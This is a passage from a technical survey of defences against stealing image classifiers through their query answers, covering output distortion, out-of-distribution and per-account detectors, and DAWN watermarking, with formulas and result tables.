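Against MAD-argmax, which keeps the top class unchanged, an attacker who trained only on the labels could make a copy that performed as well as one stolen from an undefended model. MAD without this restriction still lowered the accuracy of such an attacker's copy by nine percentage points. Orekondy and colleagues nevertheless found that discarding the probabilities was the best way around their defence.

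### Gradient redirection

MAD pushes each update away from its original direction but does not control where it goes. Mazeika and colleagues let the owner choose a direction v in the space of weights and push every update along it as far as possible:

maximise ⟨Gᵀỹ, v⟩

subject to the same limit ε. This can be rewritten as the inner product of ỹ with Gv, a list that contains one number for each class. The number is the value of giving probability to that class. The best false answer takes ε/2 of the probability from the least valuable classes and gives it to the most valuable one.

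Suppose the values are −1 for cat, 0 for dog and 2 for fox, and ε is 0.4. The owner moves 0.2 from cat to fox and returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The total value rises from −0.5 to 0.1, and Mazeika and colleagues prove that no other answer within the limit gives a higher total. They also avoid computing G by differentiating twice, which gives Gv directly. This takes about as much computation as three extra passes through the stand-in, regardless of how many classes the victim has.

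The complete defence, GRAD², uses the same direction for every query, a vector of ones, so that the errors reinforce each other during training. In the paper's experiments, copies made more errors under GRAD² than under the best earlier defences at most levels of distortion.

In the same experiments, modest distortion did little to hinder an attacker who had photographs matching the ten classes of CIFAR-10. With the distortion limited to 0.5, a copy trained on MAD's answers had an error rate of 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a copy trained on answers with random distortions of the same size.

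### Noise transition matrices

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, moved the expensive calculation to the time before the service opens. The owner prepares one matrix T and multiplies every posterior by it:

ỹ = yT

Each row of T describes how the probability of one class spreads over all the classes, and its entries add up to 1. Take these rows:

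| True class | Share to cat | Share to dog | Share to fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Fox | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The posterior 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 becomes 0.43, 0.20 and 0.37, and cat is still the most probable class. A less certain posterior of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 becomes 0.36, 0.22 and 0.42, which changes the label from cat to fox. The victim loses some accuracy even though each class keeps the largest share of its own probability.

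To find a damaging matrix, the owner trains T against a stand-in for the attacker. In each round, the owner calculates how the stand-in's weights would change after one training step on the distorted answers. The owner then adjusts T to reduce

λ · (−log ỹₖ) + (1 − λ) · (−log(1 − gₖ))

where k is the victim's original label and gₖ is the probability the stand-in gives it after that step. The first term keeps the original label likely in the distorted answer, the second makes the stand-in unlikely to learn it, and λ balances the two. After setting any negative entries of T to zero and rescaling the rows, the owner trains the stand-in for one step and starts the next round. Once the service is running, the only extra work is the matrix multiplication.

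The pattern of errors matters as well as their amount. In one test on CIFAR-10, a copy reached 32.4% accuracy when the defense used the trained matrix, and 71.4% when it used a matrix with the same overall amount of noise spread evenly over the wrong classes. The victim was about one percentage point less accurate with the trained matrix, which seems far too little to explain the difference.

Wu and colleagues also compared several defences with the same loss of accuracy for the victim. The table shows the accuracy of copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.3% accurate. Some attackers had CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other kinds of objects, and others had ImageNet photographs matching CIFAR-10's ten classes.

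| Defence | Other objects, victim loses 1 point | Other objects, victim loses 5 points | Matching photographs, victim loses 1 point | Matching photographs, victim loses 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random distortion | 84.2% | 74.2% | 89.0% | 87.1% |
| MAD | 80.6% | 69.1% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| GRAD² | 77.4% | 71.4% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Transition matrix | 61.8% | 42.2% | 84.1% | 77.5% |

Without a defence, the copies reached 85.2% accuracy when the attacker used images of other objects and 91.8% with matching photographs. The transition matrix had the strongest effect of the four in every column, but its advantage depended on the attacker's data. When it lowered the victim's accuracy by one point, the copy's accuracy fell by 23 points with other objects and by fewer than 8 with matching photographs. In the last column, Adaptive Misinformation, Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence against unfamiliar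 inputs, did slightly better than the transition matrix, at 76.7%.

### Attackers who clean the answers

In all of these comparisons, the attacker trains on the answers without altering them. A more careful attacker first tries to remove the distortion.

An attacker's simplest way to undo the distortion is to send the same image many times and average the replies. This works if the owner adds fresh random noise to each reply, but not against MAD or a transition matrix, because both always turn the same image's posterior into the same false answer. Orekondy and colleagues tested repeated queries, with and without random cropping and flipping of the image, and found that MAD withstood both.

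An attacker can also try to learn the inverse of the distortion. Lee and colleagues gave an attacker 16,670 pairs of true and distorted answers, which a real attacker would not have, and trained a small network to recover the true answers from the distorted ones. The network recovered part of the lost information, but the resulting copy agreed with the CIFAR-10 victim on 22% of inputs. This was worse than using the distorted answers directly, and below the 78% that the attacker got from labels.

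A transition matrix looks more vulnerable to this approach. If the victim model assigns almost all its probability to "cat" for a photograph, it returns almost exactly the cat row of T. An attacker could therefore recover roughly the whole matrix from one clear photograph of each class. If the matrix is invertible, as it is in the example, the attacker can multiply each distorted answer by the inverse to estimate the true posterior. With many classes or heavily rounded answers, small errors could grow and spoil the estimate.

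An attacker can also learn to undo a distortion without seeing any of the victim's undistorted probabilities. The attacker trains some classifiers and applies known defences to their outputs, which produces as many pairs of clean and distorted outputs as needed. A recovery network trained on these pairs can then remove the distortion from the victim's outputs. D-DAE, an attack that Chen, Guan and colleagues published in 2023, uses this idea of recovering clean outputs from distorted ones.

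ModelGuard, which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2024, is designed to defend against attackers who adapt in this way. It takes an information-theoretic approach, in which the owner tries to limit how much the returned answer reveals about the true one while keeping the two close. For example, the owner could return 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 whenever the true posterior is either 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each true posterior is only 0.2 away from the returned one, but no recovery network can determine from the answer which it was. The attacker still learns that the top class is cat, because both posteriors share it.

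*Black-Box Dissector* (Wang et al., 2021) shows how much an attacker can learn from labels alone. In one example, a bird classifier assigned two species probabilities of 0.136 and 0.117 for the same photograph, but the label revealed only the first species. To find out about the second, the attacker uses the surrogate to locate the part of the image that supports the first species, covers that part and queries the victim again. If the label changes, the attacker learns something the first label concealed. If it does not, the surrogate was probably relying on the wrong part of the image, and training it on both versions helps to correct this.

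The attacker also labels some photographs without querying the victim. The current surrogate classifies several versions of an unlabelled photograph, each with a different random patch covered, and the attacker averages the predictions to get the training target. This keeps the next surrogate from fitting individual false answers too closely.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier defended by prediction poisoning. The attackers used ImageNet photographs and 30,000 queries.

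| | No defence | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's accuracy | 91.6% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| Copy by KnockoffNets | 74.4% | 71.8% | 58.0% |
| Copy by Black-Box Dissector | 80.5% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| The same without the attacker's own labels | 79.0% | 78.9% | 76.5% |

Under the stronger setting of prediction poisoning, the KnockoffNets copy lost 16 points, while the Black-Box Dissector copy lost little more than one. Wang and colleagues attribute Black-Box Dissector's resistance to the attacker's own labels. The last row suggests that the covered images contributed more, because the copy still lost only 2.5 points without those labels.

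### Building the protection into the model

The attacks that restore clean answers rely on the service computing a true posterior and then altering it. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the victim model with new models that are harder to copy. Like Zhang and colleagues, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues do not assume that attackers send unfamiliar inputs.

The owner trains a new model d to imitate the original victim V on the training images. At the same time, the owner trains a simulated surrogate f to copy d from altered versions of those images, with different cropping, shape and colour. The two networks compete:

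min over d, max over f: E[ L(V(x), d(x)) ] − λ · E[ L(f(x̃), d(x̃)) ]

L measures the disagreement between two models, x is a training image and x̃ is an altered one. The surrogate is trained to reduce its disagreement with d, while d is trained to increase it without moving too far from the original victim. The owner trains three such models with different architectures and returns the average of their posteriors. Attackers copy a model best when they use the same architecture, so a mixture of three should be harder to match. This requires training three models beforehand and running all three for every query.

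Cheng and colleagues tested this defence against two attacks that generate their own images. DFME uses the returned probabilities, and DFMS-HL, a version of DFMS, uses only labels. For the methods that distort answers directly, they allowed a distance of 1.0 from the true posterior. The table shows the accuracy of the copies and includes three other recent defences, MeCo, ACT and DNF.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, probabilities | CIFAR-10, labels | CIFAR-100, probabilities | CIFAR-100, labels |
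|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 84.7% | 58.7% | 72.6% |
| Random distortion | 84.3% | 84.0% | 41.7% | 72.4% |
| Prediction poisoning | 78.1% | 84.1% | 38.7% | 71.8% |
| Gradient redirection | 79.3% | 84.3% | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| MeCo | 51.7% | 76.9% | 29.6% | 59.3% |
| ACT | 46.6% | 73.9% | 24.0% | 55.4% |
| DNF | 53.9% | 76.5% | 18.0% | 53.0% |
| MISLEADER | 40.7% | 71.0% | 15.3% | 55.8% |

Prediction poisoning and gradient redirection had almost no effect on the attacker who used labels. They took at most 0.8 points in the two label columns, which is within the variation between repeated runs. On CIFAR-10, MISLEADER took 47 points from the attacker who used probabilities and 14 from the attacker who used labels. On CIFAR-100, ACT and DNF did slightly better than MISLEADER against the attacker who used labels. The two attacks use different methods and numbers of queries, so comparing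 defences within a column is safer than comparing columns.

Honest users lost no accuracy. The three models together classified 95.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.9% for the original, probably because averaging several models removes some of their individual errors. The table covers only attackers who use generated images, but the argument for MISLEADER is about attackers whose images resemble the training data. Against KnockoffNets with such images, Cheng and colleagues report that MISLEADER beat the other defences, in many cases by more than five points, which is a much smaller margin than its lead over prediction poisoning in the table's first column.

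### When the top class must stay correct

If an owner guarantees that distortion will never change the model's top class, an attacker can keep only the top class from each answer and obtain exactly the data that a label-only service would have provided. No distortion under this guarantee can therefore protect the model better than withholding the probabilities.

The value of that protection depends on the task. When Orekondy and colleagues limited KnockoffNets to labels, the copy of their CIFAR-10 classifier lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the copy of their classifier for 200 bird species lost 23.4. The probabilities for a bird image show which species look alike, which a single label does not. Distortion may therefore help the owner of such a model somewhat, especially if each query is expensive. Black-Box Dissector narrows the accuracy gap by recovering some of this information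 from additional labels.

Distorted probabilities can still serve honest users better than labels alone, since they give at least a rough sense of the original probabilities. For the bird classifier, replacing the posterior with a label moved the answer by a distance of about 1 on average, and a distorted posterior can stay closer to the original than that. But the owner must distort the probabilities enough that they are no more useful to an attacker than the labels. Otherwise, the attacker will train on the distorted probabilities.

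To go beyond this limit, the owner has to return wrong labels for some queries. MAD without the top-class requirement does this when the victim model has low confidence. MISLEADER presumably does it too, since it hinders attackers who use only labels while staying accurate on test images. In both cases, the owner relies on the wrong labels going mostly to the thief.

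## Choosing which queries receive false answers

A wrong label harms a copy even if the attacker discards the probabilities, but it also misleads any customer who receives it. An owner can limit the harm to customers by giving false answers only to unfamiliar inputs, which attackers without suitable data send far more often than customers do. Suppose a test for unfamiliar inputs flags 70% of the attacker's queries and 5% of the customers'. Falsifying the flagged answers would corrupt 35,000 of the attacker's 50,000 training examples. Without the test, the owner would have to falsify 70% of everyone's answers to do the same damage.

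### The energy score

A simple test flags an input when the classifier's confidence, the highest probability in its posterior, is low. But networks can assign very high confidence to inputs that look nothing like their training data. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed a score based on the logits.

They started from the Gibbs distribution, a formula from physics that converts energies into probabilities. For an input x and a class y, it is

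p(y | x) = e^(−E(x, y)/T) / e^(−E(x)/T)

where E(x, y) is the energy of the input and the class together, E(x) is the energy of the input alone, and T is a constant called the temperature. Softmax has the same form:

p(y | x) = e^(f_y(x)/T) / Σᵢ e^(fᵢ(x)/T)

Here fᵢ(x) is the logit for class i. The numerators match if E(x, y) = −f_y(x), and the denominators match if

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ e^(fᵢ(x)/T)

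This is the energy score, which the owner can compute for any trained classifier without retraining it. Liu and colleagues found that high temperatures made familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart, and they recommend T = 1.

For logits of 8, 1 and 0, the sum is 2,980.96 + 2.72 + 1 = 2,984.68. Its natural logarithm is 8.00, so the energy is −8.00. For logits of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7, the sum is 3.32 + 2.46 + 2.01 = 7.79, and the energy is −2.05. The higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Confidence leads to the same conclusion for these two inputs, but not when all the logits rise together:

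| Logits | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 0.999 | −8.00 |
| 10, 3, 2 | 0.999 | −10.00 |
| 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.43 | −2.05 |

The first two rows have identical posteriors. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates such tests on images of plant diseases, explains that softmax removes the absolute size of the logits, while the energy preserves it. At T = 1, the logarithm of the confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a low energy and a large top logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference that could have distinguished them from unfamiliar inputs.

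In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier had a confidence of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 for a picture of a house number. The images' energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

Ordinary training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, but only as a side effect. The photograph of a cat with logits of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 has an energy of −2.91. The gradient at the logits is the posterior minus the correct answer, so a step of size 1 changes the logits to 2.83, 1.26 and 0.41, and the energy falls to −3.09. However, adding 5 to every logit would lower the energy by 5 without changing the loss, and nothing in ordinary training keeps the energy of a lorry photograph high.

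### Setting a threshold and widening the gap

The owner sets a threshold by computing the energy of in-distribution images that the network did not train on. If 950 out of 1,000 have an energy below −6, a threshold of −6 gives a false positive rate of 5%. The owner needs no examples of attacks for this, but the calculation doesn't measure how many attack queries the test will miss. At a false positive rate of 5%, Liu and colleagues' energy test for a CIFAR-10 classifier missed 8.3% of the images in one collection of scenes and 52.8% in a collection of textures.

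The owner can improve the test by including unfamiliar images in the training. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) introduced a method in which the owner collects a set of outliers and adds a second term to the training loss:

E_in[ L(f(x), y) ] + λ · E_out[ L(f(x′), U) ]

Here E_in and E_out are averages over the training data and the outliers, L is the loss on one image, and λ is the weight of the second term. For a classifier, U gives every class the same probability. The first term is ordinary training on labelled images. The second trains the network to give each of the three classes a probability of one third when the input is a lorry. According to the paper, networks trained this way also recognise kinds of outliers that were not in the owner's set. This matters because the owner cannot know which images an attacker will use.

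Liu and colleagues used outliers to change the energy directly. They continued training a finished classifier with an extra penalty:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

Suppose the owner sets m_in to −8 and m_out to −4. A familiar image with an energy of −6 is 2 above m_in and adds a penalty of 4. An unfamiliar image with an energy of −7 is 3 below m_out and adds 9. Images on the right side of their limit add nothing. For CIFAR-10, this extra training left the classifier's error rate at about 5%.

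The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each test missed at a false positive rate of 5%, averaged over six image collections.

| Test | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| Energy | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Confidence after outlier exposure | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Energy after fine-tuning | 3.3% | 47.6% |

Training with outliers helped far more than switching from confidence scores to energy scores. With 100 classes, however, even the best of these tests missed almost half of the unfamiliar images.

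### Adaptive Misinformation

Kariyappa and Qureshi use such a test in their defence, Adaptive Misinformation. It combines a victim model trained with outlier exposure, a second network that gives misleading answers, and a gate that switches between the two.

The owner trains the second network, f̂, on the victim's own kind of data, but with the loss

−log(1 − f̂_y(x))

where f̂_y(x) is the probability that it gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 for the correct class costs 2.30, and a probability of 0.1 costs only 0.11, so the network learns to avoid the right answer. For each query, the gate takes the victim's confidence, y_max, and returns a mixture of the two posteriors:

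ỹ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x), with α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ)))

The threshold τ determines which inputs count as unfamiliar, and ν determines how abruptly the gate switches. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000. If τ is 0.90, an input with a confidence of 0.91 has an α of 0.00005 and receives almost exactly the true answer. At a confidence of 0.89, α is 0.99995, and the answer comes almost entirely from the misleading network. Users receive a noticeable mixture only when the confidence is within a few thousandths of the threshold. At 0.901, for example, α is 0.27.

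The second network's answers should reveal as little as possible about the victim's. Prediction poisoning, by contrast, mixes a false answer into the true one, so the answer it returns is still correlated with the true one. Even when Kariyappa and Qureshi increased its distortion until the victim's accuracy for honest users fell to zero, copies of a digit classifier and a flower classifier were still about 50% accurate. Adaptive Misinformation also needs no gradient calculations and takes less than twice the computation of an undefended model.

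Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence against KnockoffNets with 50,000 queries. The outliers used to train the victim came from different collections than the attacker's images. For a classifier of 17 kinds of flowers, for example, the outliers were indoor scenes and the attacker used ImageNet. The copy of this classifier reached 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning with the same loss of accuracy for honest users. That loss was considerable, from 98.2% to about 91%. Across their experiments, they report reductions of up to 40% in the copy's accuracy for a loss of less than 0.5% in the victim's.

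Adaptive Misinformation had a smaller advantage against Jacobian-based augmentation, which started from 150 in-distribution images and ran for six rounds. When the attacker trained on labels alone, it only matched or slightly outperformed prediction poisoning.

An attacker who knows how the gate works can keep only the answers with a high top probability, since these probably came from the victim. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that few of the attacker's queries would pass the gate, so the attack would need many more queries. They also suggest smoothing the true probabilities or sharpening the false ones until both look equally confident. Smoothing would make the answers less useful to honest users who rely on the probabilities, but Kariyappa and Qureshi already consider their defence unsuitable for such users. In an earlier version of the paper, they also concede that an attacker with infinitely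 many examples could copy the whole system, including the defence.

### Judging an account by its history

A single strange photograph provides little evidence about the customer who sent it, but a long series provides more. Several detectors therefore examine all the queries from one account together.

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, looked for signs that an attacker had manufactured the inputs. For each new query, their detector calculates the distance to the nearest stored query from the same account that the victim placed in the same class. With ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. Jacobian-based augmentation moves every image by a fixed step, so the same few distances recur. After 100 queries, the detector begins using the Shapiro–Wilk test to measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the distances fit a normal distribution. It raises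 an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

This detected Jacobian-based augmentation after 120 queries to a handwritten-digit classifier, without any false alarms. The attacker's first 100 queries were natural images, so the detector needed only 20 artificial ones. A variant with larger steps escaped detection on a road-sign classifier. A stricter threshold caught it after 440 queries, but also raised many false alarms for a simulated car that sent successive pictures of the same sign as it approached. Attackers can also add useless queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten useless queries for every attack query, depending on the attack and the classifier.

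KnockoffNets sends natural photographs, and the distances between them look much like those between an honest user's images. To detect this attack, *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) measures how hard each query is for the victim to classify. The owner saves several versions of the network during training, and all of them classify each incoming query. The query's hardness is the number of the first version from which the label stays the same. With five saved versions, numbered 0 to 4, the labels "dog, cat, cat, cat, cat" give a hardness of 1. A photograph of a lorry might get the labels "dog, fox, dog, cat, fox", which give a hardness of 4.

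The detector counts how many of an account's queries fall at each level of hardness and compares the resulting histogram with that of ordinary images, using the Pearson distance, which is 1 minus their correlation. If 70%, 12%, 8%, 6% and 4% of ordinary images fall at levels 0 to 4, and an account's shares are 20%, 15%, 20%, 20% and 25%, the correlation is −0.10 and the distance is 1.10. To set the threshold, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues drew 40,000 random sequences of ordinary images and took the largest distance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, with five saved versions and 100 queries per account, the threshold was 0.044.

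With 11 saved versions and 100 queries per account, the detector identified every simulated attacker against the CIFAR-10 classifier, including those using KnockoffNets, with a false positive rate of 0.02%. With five versions, it caught about 94% of the KnockoffNets attackers. PRADA caught fewer than 5% of them, even after 500 queries. Hardness detection stores only five or 11 numbers per account, but the owner has to run that many networks for every query.

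*D-ADD* describes a defence that looks at an account's most recent queries, usually the last 16 or 32. For each one, it stores the features, the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. It groups these by predicted class and compares the mean and spread of each group with those of the training images in that class. With a single feature, the distance for one class would be

(μ_r − μ_a)² + (σ_r − σ_a)²

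where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, r stands for the training images and a for the account. If cats in the training data have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and an account's supposed cats have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5.

The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of queries in each class. Suppose the victim classed 12 of the last 16 queries as cats, with a distance of 5, and four as dogs, with a distance of 1. The score is then 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4. Comparing class by class protects a customer who sends only cats, whose queries would look suspicious if compared with the training data as a whole. If the score exceeds a threshold, the owner returns a random answer.

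The table shows the accuracy of KnockoffNets copies reported in *D-ADD*, whose comparison includes categorical inference poisoning.

| Victim | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | Categorical inference poisoning | D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 77.2% | 75.6% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.3% | 51.0% | 32.8% | 3.2% |
| 17 kinds of flowers | 82.4% | 27.2% | 12.9% | 6.9% |

Under D-ADD, the copies did little better than guessing, and the victim models lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. The copy of the CIFAR-100 classifier was more accurate under Adaptive Misinformation than without a defence, perhaps because not all the figures come from the same experiments. D-ADD's designers ran this comparison themselves, and their attackers had no in-distribution data.

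### Unusual honest queries and familiar-looking attacks

Honest users also send unfamiliar inputs, such as photos from a different camera or a different kind of handwriting. *D-ADD* measured how this affects several detectors. The table shows the share of attack queries that each detector missed when its threshold let 95% of honest queries through.

| Victim's task | Honest queries | Attack queries | Confidence | Energy | PRADA | D-ADD |
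|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Test images | Clothing | 5.3% | 2.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Digits | Digits from another source | Clothing | 56.8% | 53.1% | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images | CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 35.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar objects from another source | CIFAR-100 | 57.8% | 58.1% | 49.2% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Test images | CIFAR-10 | 60.1% | 65.2% | 70.2% | 4.8% |
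| Clothing | Test images | Digits | 90.6% | 91.8% | 95.2% | 0.0% |

When the honest digits came from another source, the energy test missed 53.1% of the attack queries instead of 2.2%. The experiment set a new threshold for each kind of honest query, which is why the change led to more missed attacks. A real owner would have set the threshold beforehand, so the same change in customers' images would have raised the false positive rate instead.

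Attack images can also resemble the training data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs of similar size and style, and the energy test missed 65.2% of the CIFAR-10 images sent to a CIFAR-100 classifier. However, the test also missed 91.8% of the handwritten digits sent to a clothing classifier, although digits look nothing like clothes, so visual similarity is a poor guide to which images it will miss. Energy was also no better than confidence in most comparisons, whereas it clearly outperformed confidence in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

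D-ADD performed much better, partly because it adjusts the features before comparing them. It moves a query's features towards the centres of the classes, strongly if the victim is confident about one class and weakly if the probabilities are spread out. This brings an unusual photograph of a cat closer to the other cats and leaves most lorries where they were. For the CIFAR-100 classifier and a window of 32 queries, the adjustment reduced the share of missed attack queries from over 30% to less than 5%.

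### Queries spread over many accounts

Detectors that rely on an account's history fail if the history is too short. The hardness detector in Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' main test needs 100 queries to reach a decision, and PRADA needs about as many. An attacker who needs 50,000 answers can therefore avoid both by spreading the queries across roughly 500 accounts. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues assume that each user has one account, tied to an email address or phone number. An attacker can easily get that many email addresses, so tying accounts to them offers little protection unless the model's owner checks identities more carefully.

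D-ADD's short window increases the number of accounts this evasion requires. A new account's window is filled with training images so that new customers are not wrongly flagged. The first few attack queries can pass for the same reason. After 16 queries, a 16-image window contains only the attacker's images. Even if all 16 queries received true answers, the attacker would need 3,125 accounts to make 50,000 queries this way. *D-ADD* likewise estimates that evasion would take thousands of accounts. A smaller window would raise this number but make the detector less accurate.

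The number of accounts an attacker uses does not affect tests of single queries, such as the energy score and Adaptive Misinformation's gate. An owner can combine these tests with an account-based detector, but doing so may flag more honest queries.

### Attackers with in-distribution images

An attacker with some in-distribution images can hide other queries among them. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues gave attackers 1,000 such images and let them repeat these for up to 90% of their queries. At 90%, the detector could not reliably recognise KnockoffNets attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier, even after 4,000 queries. The attack then needed ten times as many queries, because only one in ten returned a new answer for an image from the attacker's main collection.

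Hiding suspicious queries among normal ones worked badly against D-ADD. In one test, the attacker mixed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, which resembled an honest customer's queries, with a larger number from CIFAR-100. The copy reached 89.4% accuracy without a defence and 27.5% with D-ADD. A copy trained only on the answers to the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images reached 70.5%, so the attacker would have done better to leave out the CIFAR-100 images.

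All these detectors measure how unusual the inputs are, so none can distinguish an attacker who sends in-distribution queries from a legitimate user. *D-ADD* excludes such attackers on the grounds that anyone with enough in-distribution data could train a comparable model without the victim. But the tests in *Attackers Can Do Better* showed how much an attacker with suitable photographs but no labels can gain from the victim. Zhang and colleagues therefore also falsify the answers to a few difficult in-distribution queries, to plant a mark in the attacker's copy.

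## Marking a copy so that its origin can be shown

An owner can mark a copy by returning chosen wrong labels for a few of the thief's queries. Suppose the owner's model returns "fox" for one photograph of a cat. A large network can memorise such an exception, so a copy trained on this answer will probably label that photograph "fox" too, while still classifying other cats correctly. An unrelated network would most likely label it "cat". An owner who finds a suspicious service can send it a few dozen such photographs and count how many of the planted labels it returns. Researchers call these inputs and their planted labels a trigger set.

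Earlier marks for neural networks add a trigger set, inputs with planted labels, to the victim's training data. This helps identify a stolen model file, but a copy trained on the victim's answers may never learn the mark, because the thief may never query anything that resembles the trigger inputs. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tested marks made from out-of-distribution inputs. Copies trained from scratch on the victim's labels agreed closely with the victim on ordinary inputs, but they matched the planted labels no more often than chance on any of four datasets. An owner who falsifies answers to the thief's queries avoids this problem, because the thief then trains on the marked examples.

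### DAWN

In *DAWN*, Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) proposed a program that sits between the model and its customers and falsifies a tiny share of the answers. The program does not change the model or try to tell thieves from honest users.

For each query, the program feeds the input and a secret key into a keyed hash function, which produces 256 bits that look random. It reads the first 128 bits as a number and selects the query if

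number < r · 2¹²⁸

where r is the share of answers that the owner wants to falsify. With r = 0.4%, this selects about four queries in every thousand. A thief without the key cannot predict which ones. The same input always gives the same result, so asking again, or from another account, reveals nothing.

The other 128 bits determine how the program shuffles the highest probabilities in the posterior. For example, 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox could become 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, which changes the label to "fox". Because the shuffle is different for each input, a thief who discovers some of the planted answers cannot use them to recover the true ones.

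A thief could still test an answer by changing a single pixel. The altered image's new hash would probably not select it, so the label would switch back to "cat". To prevent this, Szyller and colleagues suggest hashing a simplified description of the image. They take the numbers from a middle layer of the victim model and replace each with 1 if it exceeds its median on the training images, and with 0 otherwise. In a test with ten altered versions of each handwritten digit, over 85% of the planted answers stayed consistent under small changes. Their other experiments hashed the images directly.

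The owner sets r by dividing the number of planted labels a convincing test needs by the number of queries a useful copy needs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Szyller and colleagues calculated that 109 planted labels in 100,000 queries would be enough, a share of 0.11%. For a classifier with 256 classes, 27 labels would be enough, because a chance match is less likely. The share stayed below 0.5% for all six of their classifiers.

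To prevent later disputes, the owner publishes timestamped hashes of the model and of each account's trigger set. These commit the owner to the contents without revealing them. When the owner accuses someone, a trusted judge receives the model and the trigger set and carries out the following checks:

1. The model and the trigger set match their published hashes, and the owner registered the model first.
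2. The owner's model, without the program in front of it, does not give the planted labels.
3. The suspect model repeats enough of the planted labels. In the experiments, it had to repeat more than half.

The accused can rebut the accusation by proving that they registered their own model before the owner did. Since each account has its own trigger set, a match also identifies the account that collected the answers.

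Szyller and colleagues tested DAWN against KnockoffNets and against an attack that generates artificial inputs from a few seed images. The table shows the copies' accuracy and the share of planted labels they reproduced.

| Victim | Attack | Accuracy without DAWN | Accuracy with DAWN | Planted labels repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Artificial inputs | 95.0% | 78.9% | 100.0% |
| Road signs, small network | Artificial inputs | 61.0% | 61.4% | 98.2% |
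| CIFAR-10, small network | Artificial inputs | 60.0% | 61.0% | 71.2% |
| Road signs, large network | KnockoffNets | 97.4% | 97.7% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | KnockoffNets | 88.3% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| Objects in 256 classes | KnockoffNets | 72.7% | 72.0% | 93.5% |

Every copy passed the judge's test. Elsewhere, the paper gives a figure of 72.5% for the copy of the large road-sign network, which would still have been enough to pass. Only the digit copy became much less accurate, so in most cases the thief would have had a working product.

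A thief can try to stop the surrogate from memorising the planted labels. Szyller and colleagues tested this by planting 250 labels and training surrogates with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. At its most accurate, one small CIFAR-10 network reached 77% accuracy and repeated only 25% of the planted labels. Large CIFAR-10 networks trained with dropout still repeated at least 97%. A thief can also search for the planted examples, but a published detection method found 27% of them and discarded 26% of the correct examples, so it did no better than discarding data at random.

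### How many matches are convincing

Suppose a suspect model repeats 45 of 100 planted labels. The owner needs to know how likely an unrelated model would be to do the same. If it matches each label with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least k matches out of n is

P = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i labels out of n. For n = 100 and k = 45, the result depends heavily on q:

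| Match rate of an unrelated model | Expected matches | Chance of 45 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | About 2 in 10¹⁹ |
| 20% | 20 | About 1 in 70 million |
| 30% | 30 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Szyller and colleagues assume for simplicity that q is 1 divided by the number of classes, or 10% for ten classes. For clear photographs, this probably favours the accused, because an accurate unrelated model gives the correct label and rarely matches a wrong one. For ambiguous photographs, it can be far too low. If the victim model gives "cat" and "fox" similar probabilities and the owner plants "fox", many unrelated networks may also output "fox". DAWN shuffles only the highest probabilities, so it will sometimes plant a plausible label like this. The problem is worse for PBD, which deliberately uses difficult queries.

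A service with a million customers has a million trigger sets. If the owner compares a suspect model with all of them, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching an unrelated model, about 1,000 sets will match by accident. Szyller and colleagues allow for this by requiring the chance of an accidental match to be a million times smaller for each set, but their calculation still relies on the assumed value of q.

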